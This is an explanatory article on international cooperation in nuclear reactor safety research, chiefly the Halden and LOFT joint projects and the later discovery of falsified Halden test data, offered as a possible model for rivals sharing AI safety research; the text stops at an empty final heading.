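# International cooperation on nuclear reactor safety research as a model for AI

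## Reactor safety research and the nuclear technology that stayed national

Reactor safety research is the study of how nuclear reactors fail, how to prevent failures and how to limit the harm when they happen. Since 1958 states have shared a good deal of it, including reactor experiments, accident data, tests of simulation programs and reports of problems in operating reactors. Many of these states competed to sell reactors, and some aimed nuclear weapons at each other. They kept their reactor designs as commercial property and their weapons as national secrets. Some researchers now ask whether rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) could similarly share safety research while keeping other work to themselves.

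### Fission, decay heat and the melting of a core

A power reactor produces heat to boil water. Its fuel is uranium dioxide pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it can split, or fission, into two fragments that fly apart and heat the fuel around them. The split also frees two or three neutrons, some of which split more nuclei. Engineers describe this chain reaction with a multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1 the power holds steady, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Operators adjust k with control rods and dissolved boron, both of which absorb neutrons.

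They have time to do this only because a few of the neutrons are delayed. About 99.3% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear almost at once. The rest, a fraction that physicists write as β, appear between a few tenths of a second and several tens of seconds later. As long as k stays below roughly 1 + β, the reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so the power changes slowly enough for the rods to control it. Above that value, the power can rise too fast to control. IRSN's *Nuclear Power Reactor Core Melt Accidents* (2023), a survey of the field by France's nuclear safety institute, gives Chernobyl as the example of such a rise.

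A reactor core can also be destroyed after the chain reaction has stopped. Many fission fragments are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, which the control rods cannot prevent. In the first seconds after shutdown, this decay heat is about 5% of the reactor's previous power according to the European Nuclear Society's *residual heat*, or nearer 7% according to the Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. The figure depends on how long the reactor has been running and at what power. It falls to between 1.5 and 2% after an hour and between about 0.6 and 1% after a day. For a French reactor with an electrical output of 900 megawatts, IRSN puts the heat at 40 megawatts after an hour and 16 after a day. Sixteen megawatts can boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour, and operators have to keep replacing that water.

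Three barriers separate a reactor's fuel from the outside world. The innermost is the cladding around the fuel. The second is the cooling circuit, which in a pressurised water reactor holds water at about 300 °C and 155 times atmospheric pressure. The third is the containment, a gas-tight building of thick concrete that encloses the circuit. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the reactor loses the water that carries heat away from its fuel. IRSN estimates that a 10 cm break in the circuit will leave the fuel rods completely uncovered in 30 minutes if the emergency system injects no water.

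Fuel left uncovered by water heats up. Between 700 and 900 °C the cladding loses its strength, and if the pressure outside is low enough, it swells and bursts. From around 1200 °C the zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam. The reaction produces hydrogen, which can explode later, and heat, which in places exceeds the decay heat and speeds up the reaction. Metal parts melt first and the oxides follow above 1800 °C, until the core slumps into corium, a molten mixture of fuel, cladding and structural material. Corium can breach the bottom of the steel reactor vessel within tens of minutes or hours. Outside the vessel it erodes the concrete floor, and the gases from the concrete slowly raise the pressure in the building.

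By the time the fuel melts, nearly all the volatile fission products, including iodine and caesium, have left it. How much of this material reaches the public depends mostly on the last barrier, the containment building. Specialists call the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material released in an accident its source term. In IRSN's reference cases for a 900-megawatt reactor, 40% of the caesium in the core escapes if the containment fails within hours, compared with 0.35% if it holds for longer and the gases leave only by indirect routes that trap much of the material. Noble gases such as xenon escape in both cases.

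### Who held which knowledge

Nuclear knowledge falls, roughly, into three bodies, and different people controlled each of them.

Governments kept nuclear weapons and naval propulsion to themselves, although they had considered international control. Backovsky and Bryson recount in *Going Nuclear?* that the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in 1946 and the Soviet Union vetoed it. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority. After the veto, each state left bomb designs and submarine reactors to its own military and laboratories.

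Commercial designs and fuel belonged to the vendors, the companies that build and sell reactors, and governments decided what they could export. This technology had commercial and sometimes strategic value, so vendors had good reason to guard their designs even from allies. *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, a New Paradigms Forum essay that treats China's nuclear industry as a tool of the Chinese state, attributes a considerable part of the industry's growth to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology.

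The remaining knowledge concerns how reactors behave in accidents, such as how quickly cladding oxidises in steam, how much iodine a melting fuel rod releases, and whether water can cool corium that has reached the concrete. Regulators, state laboratories and technical institutes developed much of this knowledge, often with operators and vendors.

Safety research was the easiest nuclear research to share, mainly because the physics hardly changes from one plant to another. The phenomena in IRSN's survey can occur in French and foreign pressurised water reactors of different models, and to a large extent in boiling water reactors like those at Fukushima. A Belgian regulator can therefore use a Japanese measurement without seeing the Japanese plant's drawings. The measurement also reveals little that a country would want to protect, since it is no help in building a bomb and only a little help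 in selling a reactor.

Cost also encouraged countries to share safety research. Researchers cannot melt down a full-size power reactor as an experiment, so they study single phenomena with small quantities of material, build the results into safety codes (computer programs that simulate how a reactor behaves in an accident), and check the codes against a few larger experiments, which are expensive and hard to interpret. IRSN considers the field too vast for any one national programme, and most countries have specialised in some part of it. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, though, because weapons programmes were also very expensive and rivals did not pool them.

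Accident knowledge and commercial knowledge were never fully separate. Research on corium contributed to the "core catcher", a compartment under the reactor vessel that collects and cools a molten core, which is now part of a commercial product, the European Pressurised Water Reactor. Some of the codes also have commercial owners. An American company, Fauske & Associates, developed MAAP, one of the main codes. Sandia National Laboratories wrote another, MELCOR, for the US nuclear regulator, and also does engineering for American nuclear weapons. The same institution could therefore hold safety research it was free to share and weapons knowledge it could not discuss.

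### The organisations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is part of the United Nations system. Its best-known task is checking that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. On safety, it publishes standards, sends teams of experts to plants when governments ask, and supports the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996. Under the convention, states report to one another on how they meet their obligations. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, an overview from the industry's trade body, calls the convention an incentive instrument because it relies on its members' common interest rather than control or sanctions.

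The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), founded in 1958, is smaller and belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy market economies. The NEA defines nuclear safety to include both preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences. It conducts its safety research work through the Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI), which dates from 1 February 1973, according to NEA records. *International cooperation in nuclear safety and licensing*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, describes the committee's two aims as widening the technical data available to regulators and bringing about international agreement on important safety issues. The committee's working groups identify unanswered questions and propose experiments. Because the OECD has no budget for these experiments, the participants pay for them, usually through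 a joint project, a cost-shared research programme that interested countries can choose whether to join, according to the NEA.

The difference in membership matters for any argument about rivals. The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the beginning but never joined the NEA. Russia joined the NEA in 2013, and the OECD Council has since suspended it. So for most of the NEA's history, the countries sharing through it competed commercially but were political allies or at least on good terms.

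Neither agency can order a plant to shut down. National regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which license and inspect reactors, hold that power. Operators, the utilities that run the plants, are primarily responsible for safety and know most about daily failures. Since 1989 they have had their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. These roles mix in research, as when French work on core melt brought together IRSN, the state atomic energy commission CEA, the operator EDF and the vendor AREVA.

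### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators failed at a nearly new reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, so the operators believed it was shut while about 60 tonnes of coolant an hour escaped through it. Because of a misleading water-level reading, they also thought the circuit was filling up, and they cut back the emergency injection. IRSN estimates that the fuel began to be uncovered after 112 minutes. Nearly half the core melted, and about 20 tonnes of it ran to the bottom of the vessel, which held. Very little radioactive material escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average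 dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. The accident's larger effect was on research, because many specialists had until then regarded core melt as theoretical.

On 26 April 1986, during a low-power test at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, the chain reaction in one reactor ran out of control and explosions tore the reactor open. The official explanation for the loss of control changed over the following years. The plant had no Western-style containment, so the core lay open to the air, and the fire lasted ten days (IAEA, 2006). All the xenon-133 escaped, along with 50 to 60% of the iodine-131. The NEA (2022) estimates the iodine-131 release at about 1,760 petabecquerels (a petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second). The release came in two waves. The second, between the seventh and tenth days, coincided with very high temperatures in the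 molten core. It ended abruptly, perhaps because the debris melted through the shield beneath it and cooled.

According to NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015), the earthquake of 11 March 2011 damaged the lines that supplied Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant with electricity, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. The chain reactions had already stopped, but decay heat melted three cores. More than 160,000 residents had to flee, according to the Reuters report *Fukushima radiation unlikely to raise cancer rates, U.N. experts say*. *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires*, by the French regulator ASNR, puts the release of caesium-137 at about 10 petabecquerels, or 1.3% of what the cores held, compared with 85 petabecquerels and 30% at Chernobyl. It puts the xenon release higher at Fukushima, at 7,300 petabecquerels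 compared with 6,500 at Chernobyl. Fukushima's containments account for much of the difference in caesium. Although damaged, they kept in most of the radioactive material from the molten fuel, according to the *UNSCEAR 2020/2021 Report (8/8)* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, which cites the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation.

### The question for AI

Safety research, in AI as in nuclear power, aims to prevent or limit harm from a technology, while capability research aims to make it more powerful or cheaper. Governments worry most about sharing capability research on frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) starts from nuclear precedents, including the American decision in the early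 1960s to share with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. It then lists the risks of joint work on AI safety, which might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. Most writers use nuclear weapons as the precedent for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and much of that literature concerns arms races, deterrence and international control. One exception is Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technologies took far more trust than sharing simple ones. In reactor research, states could share a body of accident physics while keeping their designs and weapons to themselves. Whether AI has a comparable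 body of safety work, which rivals could share without sharing capability, depends on the technology as much as on diplomacy.

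## The Halden Reactor Project in Norway

The longest-running shared facility was a small reactor inside a cliff at Halden, a town in south-east Norway. It began as a national project. Norway's Institute for Atomic Energy (later the Institute for Energy Technology, IFE) had planned to work on it with the Netherlands, but the Dutch withdrew when research reactors became available in the United States, as Eriksson, Olsson and Hallonsten recount in *Evaluation of the Swedish participation in the Halden Reactor Project 2006–2014* (2016), a study for Sweden's regulator. In June 1958, a year before the reactor was fully operational, twelve countries agreed to use it together. *First report on the activities of the agency*, from the European Nuclear Energy Agency (later the NEA), lists the agreement among the agency's first acts, alongside the founding of Eurochemic, a company for reprocessing spent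 fuel. IFE remained the owner and became the operating agent, the organisation that runs a joint project's test facility and carries out its experiments. The members have renewed the agreement about every three years since.

The first programmes were closer to capability research than to safety research, because members wanted the basic reactor physics they needed to start their own nuclear power programmes. During the 1960s, vendors began to sell complete commercial designs, and researchers at Halden turned to studying how reactors and their fuel perform in operation. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the joint programme settled on safety and reliability only in the late 1990s, and by then companies were increasingly developing new fuels and materials under separate contracts.

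Norway never built a nuclear power plant. It had planned to in the early 1970s, but public opinion shifted after the discovery of North Sea oil, and the government dropped the idea after the Three Mile Island accident. Norway therefore had no reactor vendor to favour, which probably made it easier for competitors to trust it as the host. The accident also raised interest in Halden's second line of work, control rooms. In 1983 IFE opened a simulated control room, where researchers could study why crews make mistakes like those of the operators at Three Mile Island.

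### The reactor and its members

The Halden reactor produced at most 25 megawatts of heat, about a hundredth as much as a large power reactor. It used heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, at about 235 °C and 34 times atmospheric pressure. These conditions were much milder than those in a commercial reactor, so utilities would have learned little from a fuel rod placed directly in the core. IFE's engineers therefore built pressure flasks into the core and connected them to separate water loops, which could reproduce the conditions in pressurised water, boiling water or Canadian heavy-water reactors. In 2013, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that Halden had 11 such loops and ran about 30 experiments at a time.

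Halden's particular strength was measuring fuel during irradiation, which is harder than examining it after it has left a reactor. Instruments inside the test rigs sent out more than 2,000 signals, which a computer logged every half second. Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory told the magazine that Halden supplied about 23% of the data behind its fuel codes, and 75 to 80% of the data on fuel temperature.

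Members came in two classes. Each signatory country had one organisation with a vote on the board, while "associated parties" could attend and comment but not vote. Both classes paid and received all the joint results, according to the NRC's *Members of the Halden Reactor Project*. Around 2014 the signatories included regulators, state laboratories, the French utility EDF and the Russian fuel company TVEL. Westinghouse, General Electric's fuel business and Mitsubishi Nuclear Fuel were associated parties. These companies competed to sell fuel to the same utilities. Two Russian institutes were associated parties by 2011, before Russia joined the NEA. The joint programme also tested fuel for Russian-designed reactors, and the Western vendors received those results too.

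Every three years IFE's staff drew up a list of possible experiments and visited the members, who scored each experiment. The board then approved a programme. For 2015 to 2017 the staff proposed 30 fuel and materials tests, more than the expected budget could cover, and planned to drop the least popular ones.

The fee formula weighted the size of a country's nuclear power sector at 50%, its GDP per head at 30% and its GDP at 20%. Sweden and Finland paid a surcharge because IFE's simulators copied their plants and both countries were close enough to send staff and samples easily. Sweden contributed 20 million kroner of the 418 million budget for 2012 to 2014, and would have owed about 12 million without the surcharge. Part of Sweden's contribution came as fuel samples and as reactor operators who served as test subjects in the simulator. Norway, as host, paid the largest share, which IFE's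 *The Halden Reactor Project* puts at about 35% and World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned* at about 30%.

The American regulator, the NRC, paid 33 million kroner for the same three years, or about $2 million a year, and other American members paid separately. In *NRC Participation in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 2012–2014*, Sheron (2011) told the NRC's commissioners that the agency would have produced the same data far less efficiently on its own. The agency had used the data in its decisions. In a 2005 licensing hearing over mixed uranium–plutonium fuel at the Catawba plant, for example, NRC staff entered hundreds of Halden measurements as evidence.

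### How an instrumented fuel test worked

The best-known Halden experiments are a series of simulated loss-of-coolant accidents called IFA-650 (short for "instrumented fuel assembly"). They tested fuel with high burnup. Burnup is the amount of energy a kilogram of fuel has produced, measured in megawatt-days. Utilities had moved to higher burnup, but the safety limits for loss-of-coolant accidents were based on experiments that mostly used fresh fuel. To keep the core in a shape that water can still cool, those limits require that the cladding stay below 1200 °C and that no more than 17% of it oxidise.

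Experts from American and French safety bodies, utilities and vendors decided that the series should investigate how much broken fuel slides down inside the rod when the cladding swells, and whether the cladding near a burst absorbs hydrogen, which would make it brittle.

The fourth test, on 25 April 2006, drew the most attention. The vendor Framatome supplied a piece of fuel rod that had reached a burnup of 92 megawatt-days per kilogram in a commercial reactor, well above any licensed limit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Significance of the Halden IFA-650 LOCA Test Results* (2010) describes the set-up. IFE's staff put a single rod about 50 cm long into a pressure flask in the core. A low level of fission in the rod simulated decay heat, and an electric heater around it simulated the hot rods that would surround it in a power reactor. Thermocouples measured the temperature of the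 cladding, heater and coolant. Other instruments recorded the pressure inside the rod, the length of the cladding and the flow of neutrons.

The staff first ran the reactor at 15 megawatts for seven to eight hours and calibrated the power. They then lowered it to 4 megawatts and opened a drain line at the bottom of the rig, so that the water around the rod escaped. The cladding began to heat up at 3.5 °C per second. After about 265 seconds, the pressure inside the rod peaked at 71 bar and the cladding began to balloon. It burst at 336 seconds, at about 790 °C.

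The pressure in the rod dropped instantly. The thermocouples at the top cooled while the lower one on the heater grew hotter, because fuel had fallen from the top of the rod and taken its heat with it. About a minute later, a radiation monitor on the drain line also reacted. The staff ended the test by shutting down the reactor and let the rod cool slowly. They didn't flood it with water, as a real emergency system would, because the vibration might have moved the fuel again.

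A gamma-ray scan then showed that 19 cm of the fuel column was missing from the top of the rod. Some of the missing fuel had dropped into the balloon, and some lay outside the rod, at the bottom of the flask. The fuel had also broken into much finer pieces than expected. In 2009 IFE repeated the experiment with sibling fuel and a higher target temperature, and saw the same behaviour.

The temperature worried regulators, because fuel had escaped from its cladding about 400 °C below the limit that was supposed to keep the core coolable. The NEA's safety committee, CSNI, asked its fuel specialists how the tests could affect regulation, and they gave a cautious answer in 2010. The rig exaggerated the effect, partly on purpose. A single rod heated evenly from all sides swells more than one with neighbours pressing against it, and the designers had given the short rod as much gas as a full-length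 one, because otherwise the pressure would have fallen too quickly to produce a good balloon. The specialists believed that little fuel would escape at burnups up to 60 or 65, and advised regulators to settle the question before licensing higher burnups. They were also somewhat reassured that the repeat test had released much less iodine than regulators usually assume.

Later work has made the finding more relevant to ordinary plants. The NRC started its own series of tests at Studsvik, a nuclear laboratory in Sweden, and these confirmed the Halden results even though the rods were heated from outside (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2016). The NRC has since put the likely onset of fine fragmentation at 55, below the 62 it already allows, while noting that fragmentation does not by itself make fuel unsafe. American companies want to go to about 75, according to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria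 and experimental basis*, and NRC staff can use the research when they review the applications. A vendor supplied the fuel for a shared test, and the result raised questions that vendors now have to answer before they can sell a more economical product.

Modellers also used the data. For the Swedish regulator, Manngård (2014) checked an American safety code against three of the tests, and Idaho National Laboratory's *LOCA IFA-650.4* uses the 2006 test to validate another code. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects* records that some of the data went into the agency's public catalogue of experiments through an IAEA modelling project.

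### Joint results and private results

IFE ran two kinds of project in the same reactor. In the joint programme, all members received the results, and IFE usually made them public five years later. Only paying members had the results during this non-disclosure period, which gave countries a reason to join. IFE also sold tests to individual companies or small groups. These "bilateral" customers owned their results, and other members did not see them.

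A fuel company could sit on the joint programme's committees, share in its findings on how fuel fails, and test its own new cladding in the same reactor without showing it to competitors. IFE expected bilateral customers to be members of the programme and asked the board before admitting anyone else.

By 2016, commercial research had grown to about half of the tests in the reactor. Eriksson and colleagues report private contracts for fuel and materials worth 293 million kroner in 2012 to 2014, and another 184 million for human factors work, compared with the joint budget of 418 million. The commercial research was not shared, but Nuclear Engineering International called the income from it essential to the project.

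The boundary between shared and private work depended more on who owned the results than on the subject. Product development tended to go into private contracts, but so did some clear safety questions. Mitsubishi, for example, used data from a private Halden project when testing the strength of Japan's ageing reactor vessels, according to Ramsdal (2022), *Haldenreaktorens hemmelige kunde i USA*, a journalist's account of his own investigation. Customers who paid for safety research could keep the results private. This made the boundary easy to apply, since nobody had to judge whether an experiment counted as "safety", but it also meant that members pooled less safety knowledge than the reactor produced.

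### The closure

In 2016, two years before the Halden reactor closed, Eriksson and colleagues thought the project's future was fairly secure. They wrote that Norway could in principle withdraw, but that the international membership and the money already invested would put pressure on it to continue.

The reactor was already offline because a safety valve had failed. On 27 June 2018 IFE announced that it would neither restart the reactor nor apply to extend the licence, which ran until 2020. Money seems to have been a bigger problem than the valve. World Nuclear News reported that IFE had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations in seven years and needed extra money from the Norwegian government in 2018. The board decided that the business risk was more than IFE could handle alone, though the employees' representatives voted against the decision.

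The members had shared the cost of the research programme, but the foundation that owned the old reactor carried much of the risk of keeping it running. The foundation could also close the reactor on its own, although about twenty countries relied on it.

Three groups of companies developing accident-tolerant fuel for the US Department of Energy had planned experiments at Halden and had to find other reactors. At a workshop in Idaho two weeks after the closure announcement, participants agreed that no single facility could replace Halden, though others could take over many of its functions. Sven van den Berghe of Belgium's nuclear research centre said, "The nuclear industry will not put all its eggs in one basket again" (World Nuclear News, *Opportunities from Halden closure discussed*, 2018). The NEA later set up FIDES-II, a framework that spreads irradiation tests across several reactors.

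The project continued after its reactor shut down, and in January 2021 its members split it in two. The fuel and materials half has been finishing its examinations of old samples, including accident tests in shielded laboratories at Studsvik, Sweden, on a budget of about €3.9 million for 2024 to 2026. Late shipments to Studsvik delayed the last of this work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Reactor Project* lists 17 countries, including China, and the European Commission as participants, and marks Russia as suspended.

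The other half, on people, technology and organisation, continues at Halden, using simulators that never depended on the reactor. According to IFE's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Halden HTO Project* (2026), its members in June 2026 included the Canadian, Japanese and Swedish regulators, the vendor Framatome, several Swedish plant operators and a reactor design institute in Shanghai. Norway's decommissioning agency took over the reactor and 125 of IFE's staff on 1 April 2025.

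IFE also collected six decades of fuel and materials results in one database, which it finished at the end of 2023. The project's members and the NEA received the database in 2024. Organisations in NEA countries can now request access through the agency's Data Bank. A new version, with the latest reports and the human factors reports up to 2021, is due at the end of 2026, when the fuel and materials project closes.

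### Falsified tests for private customers

During the restructuring in spring 2019, while IFE was planning to move the old results into a new database, employees told managers that some of the results were false. IFE hired outside investigators, who worked until June 2021 and examined eight private projects. According to IFE, they found misconduct between 1995 and 2003 in five of the projects, which involved four customers. *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024), an audit report by Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA), gives a longer period for one of the five, a test for the Canadian company AECL in which an unannounced reversal of the water flow lasted from 1995 to 2016.

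The falsification took two forms. In some projects, staff altered the data. IFE's software converted raw signals in millivolts into temperatures and pressures, and someone had added a step before the conversion, hidden from ordinary users, that adjusted the signals until the results matched the customer's specifications. The control room used a separate program, which was not affected. In other projects, staff changed the test equipment without telling the customer, and in at least one they kept two sets of drawings, an accurate one for themselves and a false one for the customer.

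DSA attributes this mainly to financial pressure. Admitting that a test had failed could have meant delays, costly rebuilding, or the loss of a large contract, and IFE had been in financial difficulty since the early 1990s. DSA also found that some managers at the time were involved or knew. In one project, the altered equipment leaked contaminated water in 1997. The leak released 5.7% of the iodine-131 permitted for a full year, compared with about 0.02% in a normal year, and exposed workers to higher doses of radiation. DSA found no sign that IFE had reported it.

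The American customer under investigation was the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry and an associated party of the joint project. IFE and the Norwegian and American authorities refused to name it. Ramsdal worked out the name from test numbers in a censored file, and the NRC confirmed it by releasing the full version after he appealed. The file consists of messages and notes that Sneve (2020), a director at DSA, sent to the NRC. According to the notes, EPRI paid for a simulation of water seeping into a cracked fuel rod, with valves no more than 50 mm from the fuel. The valves failed in the first test. For the second, staff allegedly used ordinary valves about 16 metres away, which made the test useless as a simulation of a real crack.

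It is less certain whether the investigators proved misconduct in EPRI's project in the end. In their early notes they considered misconduct more likely than not, and Ramsdal wrote in 2022 that he could not say. DSA's audit findings include a moved valve and double drawings, which closely fit the EPRI test, but the audit does not name EPRI.

Three of the four affected customers told IFE that the false results had not affected safety, and the fourth had not answered when DSA closed its audit in October 2024. IFE reported the case to Økokrim, Norway's economic and environmental crime authority, in April 2020, and DSA filed its own complaint in October 2024. According to IFE, Økokrim dismissed both, mainly because most of the matters were presumably too old to prosecute.

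The misconduct appears not to have affected the joint programme, as DSA (2020) stated based on the investigators' report. The investigators had asked about the programme in interviews, searched documents and e-mails, and checked a sample of joint tests that resembled the falsified ones. They attributed the difference to openness, since all the member countries saw the joint results. This is plausible, and staff who ran into trouble with a joint test also had no single customer to lose. But the investigators checked only a sample, and the same institute ran both kinds of test in the same reactor. If someone had adjusted a joint test in the same hidden way, the members would probably have received the adjusted figures, and openness alone might not have exposed them.

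## The Loss-of-Fluid Test project and the cost of test facilities

The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), at a federal laboratory in Idaho, became a joint facility much later than the Halden reactor, which its members shared almost from the start. The United States built LOFT, ran it alone for about seven years, and looked for partners when it was close to shutting the reactor down.

### A reactor for testing emergency cooling

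The US Atomic Energy Commission planned LOFT in 1962 for a single experiment. Engineers would run a small pressurised water reactor at full power, let it lose its coolant, and see whether the containment could withstand the meltdown. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, the commission's standards were so high that vendors refused to bid for one of the pumps, and in May 1968 construction stopped completely for a time. The history also says that some people suspected Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the commission, of taking money from LOFT for the work that interested him more, on breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. If they were right, safety research was losing money to capability research inside a single agency.

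By the time LOFT was ready in 1976, its purpose had changed. Commercial reactors had grown much larger, and vendors now fitted them with emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown altogether. Regulators relied on computer calculations to judge whether these systems would work. Critics objected that nobody had really tested one in 27 years of atomic power, Time reported. LOFT was now meant to provide measurements for checking the calculations.

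The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat and was about one-fiftieth the scale of a large plant, with fuel rods half the normal length. One of its two cooling loops worked normally, and the other had quick-opening valves that could empty the coolant into a tank to simulate a broken pipe. The NRC ran 36 experiments between 1976 and 1982. In the first large-break tests with nuclear heating, the cladding stayed much cooler than in the licensing calculations. After Three Mile Island, the NRC switched mainly to small breaks, which specialists understood less well.

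LOFT cost about $50 million a year to run, however few tests the staff performed. *Time* put the cost of one test at $10 million. GAO's *This Country's Most Expensive Light Water Reactor Safety Test Facility* (1976) collects consultants' reports on LOFT for the US Senate, which wanted to know, among other things, why nobody was using it for a meltdown experiment. If the earlier years also cost about $50 million each, the United States spent around $350 million running the reactor before other countries began to share the cost, in addition to construction costs.

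By 1980 the planned tests were mostly complete. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards recommended closing LOFT after at most two more years, unless a major new source of money appeared.

### How LOFT became a joint project

Other countries already knew what LOFT could do, because the NRC had made the results widely available and some countries had sent staff to Idaho. The LOFT team first tried to negotiate with countries one at a time. The countries were generally supportive, but the talks produced no workable way to set up a project (OECD LOFT Project, 1990). In early 1982 the US Department of Energy therefore asked the NEA to organise one, and by October enough countries had promised money.

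Palladino (1982), the NRC's chairman, told Congress to expect twelve foreign countries to join the LOFT project. Eight joined at first: Austria, Finland, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Spain followed in 1984, which made ten members with the United States. Belgium, Portugal and Turkey, also on the chairman's list, never joined. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012), LOFT was the agency's first joint project devoted entirely to safety research. Organisations from several countries had shared the work of safety experiments before. In 1980, for instance, the NRC and laboratories in Sweden and Finland were among the parties to *A Joint Project for Planning, Design, Experiment Preparation, Performance and Reporting*, an agreement to study the jets that escape from broken pipes.

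The members agreed on a budget of about $91 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission promised $25 million for 1983 and $10 million for each of the next three years, if Congress provided the money (*NRC DOE Interagency Agreement on LOFT Program Responsibility*, 1982). This $55 million was about 60% of the budget. The nine foreign members, the Department of Energy and the American utilities' research institute EPRI had to provide the remaining $36 million, so the foreign members paid at most about $4 million each on average. In return, they could help design the tests and see all the results. The Department of Energy also agreed to pay for eventually dismantling the reactor.

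The project was short of money throughout. In early 1984, when costs looked likely to pass $100 million, the members cut back the examination of used fuel and took over much of the final analysis themselves. Britain, Italy and West Germany each analysed the test it had helped to design. The members accepted this arrangement to save money, but later thought it had made them work together more closely.

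The NRC would release its newest safety codes only to countries that signed separate agreements and sent analyses in return. All the members had made such arrangements by July 1984.

### The eight experiments

The first test, in February 1983, cut off the water supply to the steam generator, which normally removes the reactor's heat. The operators cooled the core by pumping in emergency water and letting hot coolant out through a relief valve.

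Two tests that summer simulated the same small break in a pipe carrying hot water from the core, with the operators stopping the main pumps early in one test and late in the other. The designers expected an early stop to leave more water over the core, but the lowest amount of water was very similar in both tests. Steam and water had separated in the pipe near the break, an effect the codes predicted poorly, so modellers changed the codes. Italy proposed the details of a third small-break test, which was the only one to uncover the core. It began with the high-pressure emergency pumps not working. The operators recovered by releasing steam from the steam generator, which lowered the pressure until water from emergency tanks could flow in.

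The two large-break tests followed licensing cases, the accidents that a regulator requires a plant's owner to analyse. Both simulated a main pipe breaking completely, so that water escaped from both ends. The American test, in October 1983, followed the assumptions in US licensing rules as closely as possible. The British test, in February 1984, was based on the minimum emergency cooling for Sizewell, where Britain planned to build a pressurised water reactor. The British believed that LOFT made accidents look milder than they would be in a full-size plant, because in some earlier tests water had rewetted the hot fuel moments after the break. Their test was therefore designed to minimise this early cooling, with the pumps stopped early and disconnected from the flywheel that would have kept them turning. The fuel still stayed well below the point of damage in both tests.

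The last two experiments, which damaged fuel on purpose, were more expensive, but most countries had considered them an important reason to join. In December 1984 the team tried to burst 22 pressurised fuel rods and track the fission products that escaped. A gas bubble left in a pipe by mistake pushed water into the vessel too early, and only eight rods burst. The members still obtained useful measurements, partly because the newer codes could reconstruct what had gone wrong.

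The final test took place on 3 July 1985. No one would need the reactor afterwards, so the members made the conditions more severe, with changes as late as May. The central fuel bundle stayed above about 1,830 °C for more than four and a half minutes, and some spots probably passed 2,500 °C. Control rods burst and released a cloud of fine silver particles. The heating was worst when the operators let water back in. Until then, a shortage of steam had limited the reaction between steam and zirconium. The returning water supplied more steam, and the reaction produced about 80% of its hydrogen during this stage. The bundle released 14% of its fission products during reflooding, compared with 2 to 5% before. The water eventually cooled the core, but operators in a real accident need to know that it can briefly increase the heating and the release of fission products.

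LOFT had finally run a test resembling the meltdown it was built to study. Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* describes the test as the most comprehensive of its kind in any reactor. The original budget left too little for examining the damaged fuel bundle, so the members raised another $3.5 million to cut it into slices and study them. France had offered to do the cutting and to contribute data from its own Phebus reactor, but the board declined because the data fell outside the project's aims and moving the cutting to France would have saved little. The work ended in 1989. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss-of-fluid Test (LOFT) Project* puts the total cost at about $100 million and records general agreement that the facilities were irreplaceable. The members' money had kept LOFT running for a few more years and paid for its most valuable experiment, but the project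 had no way to preserve the facilities.

### Dragon and Eurochemic

The NEA's early projects other than Halden took the opposite approach, with states agreeing in 1959 to build two facilities together from scratch. The Dragon project built a 20-megawatt gas-cooled reactor in Britain and used it to test fuel at high temperatures until 1976. Eurochemic built a plant in Belgium that recovered usable material from spent fuel until 1975.

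Both were mainly capability research, and states shared them because they were too expensive for most countries at that stage. National industrial programmes later took over this kind of work. By the early 1980s, states had their own safety research programmes but were struggling to continue them without outside help, as the Nuclear Energy Agency described in 2012.

High costs can therefore lead states to cooperate on capability research too, at least while a product is far from the market. Companies have more reason to take over a promising reactor design than an experiment that melts a fuel bundle, because the experiment's results mostly help regulators and anyone who runs a similar plant.

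### What a share costs

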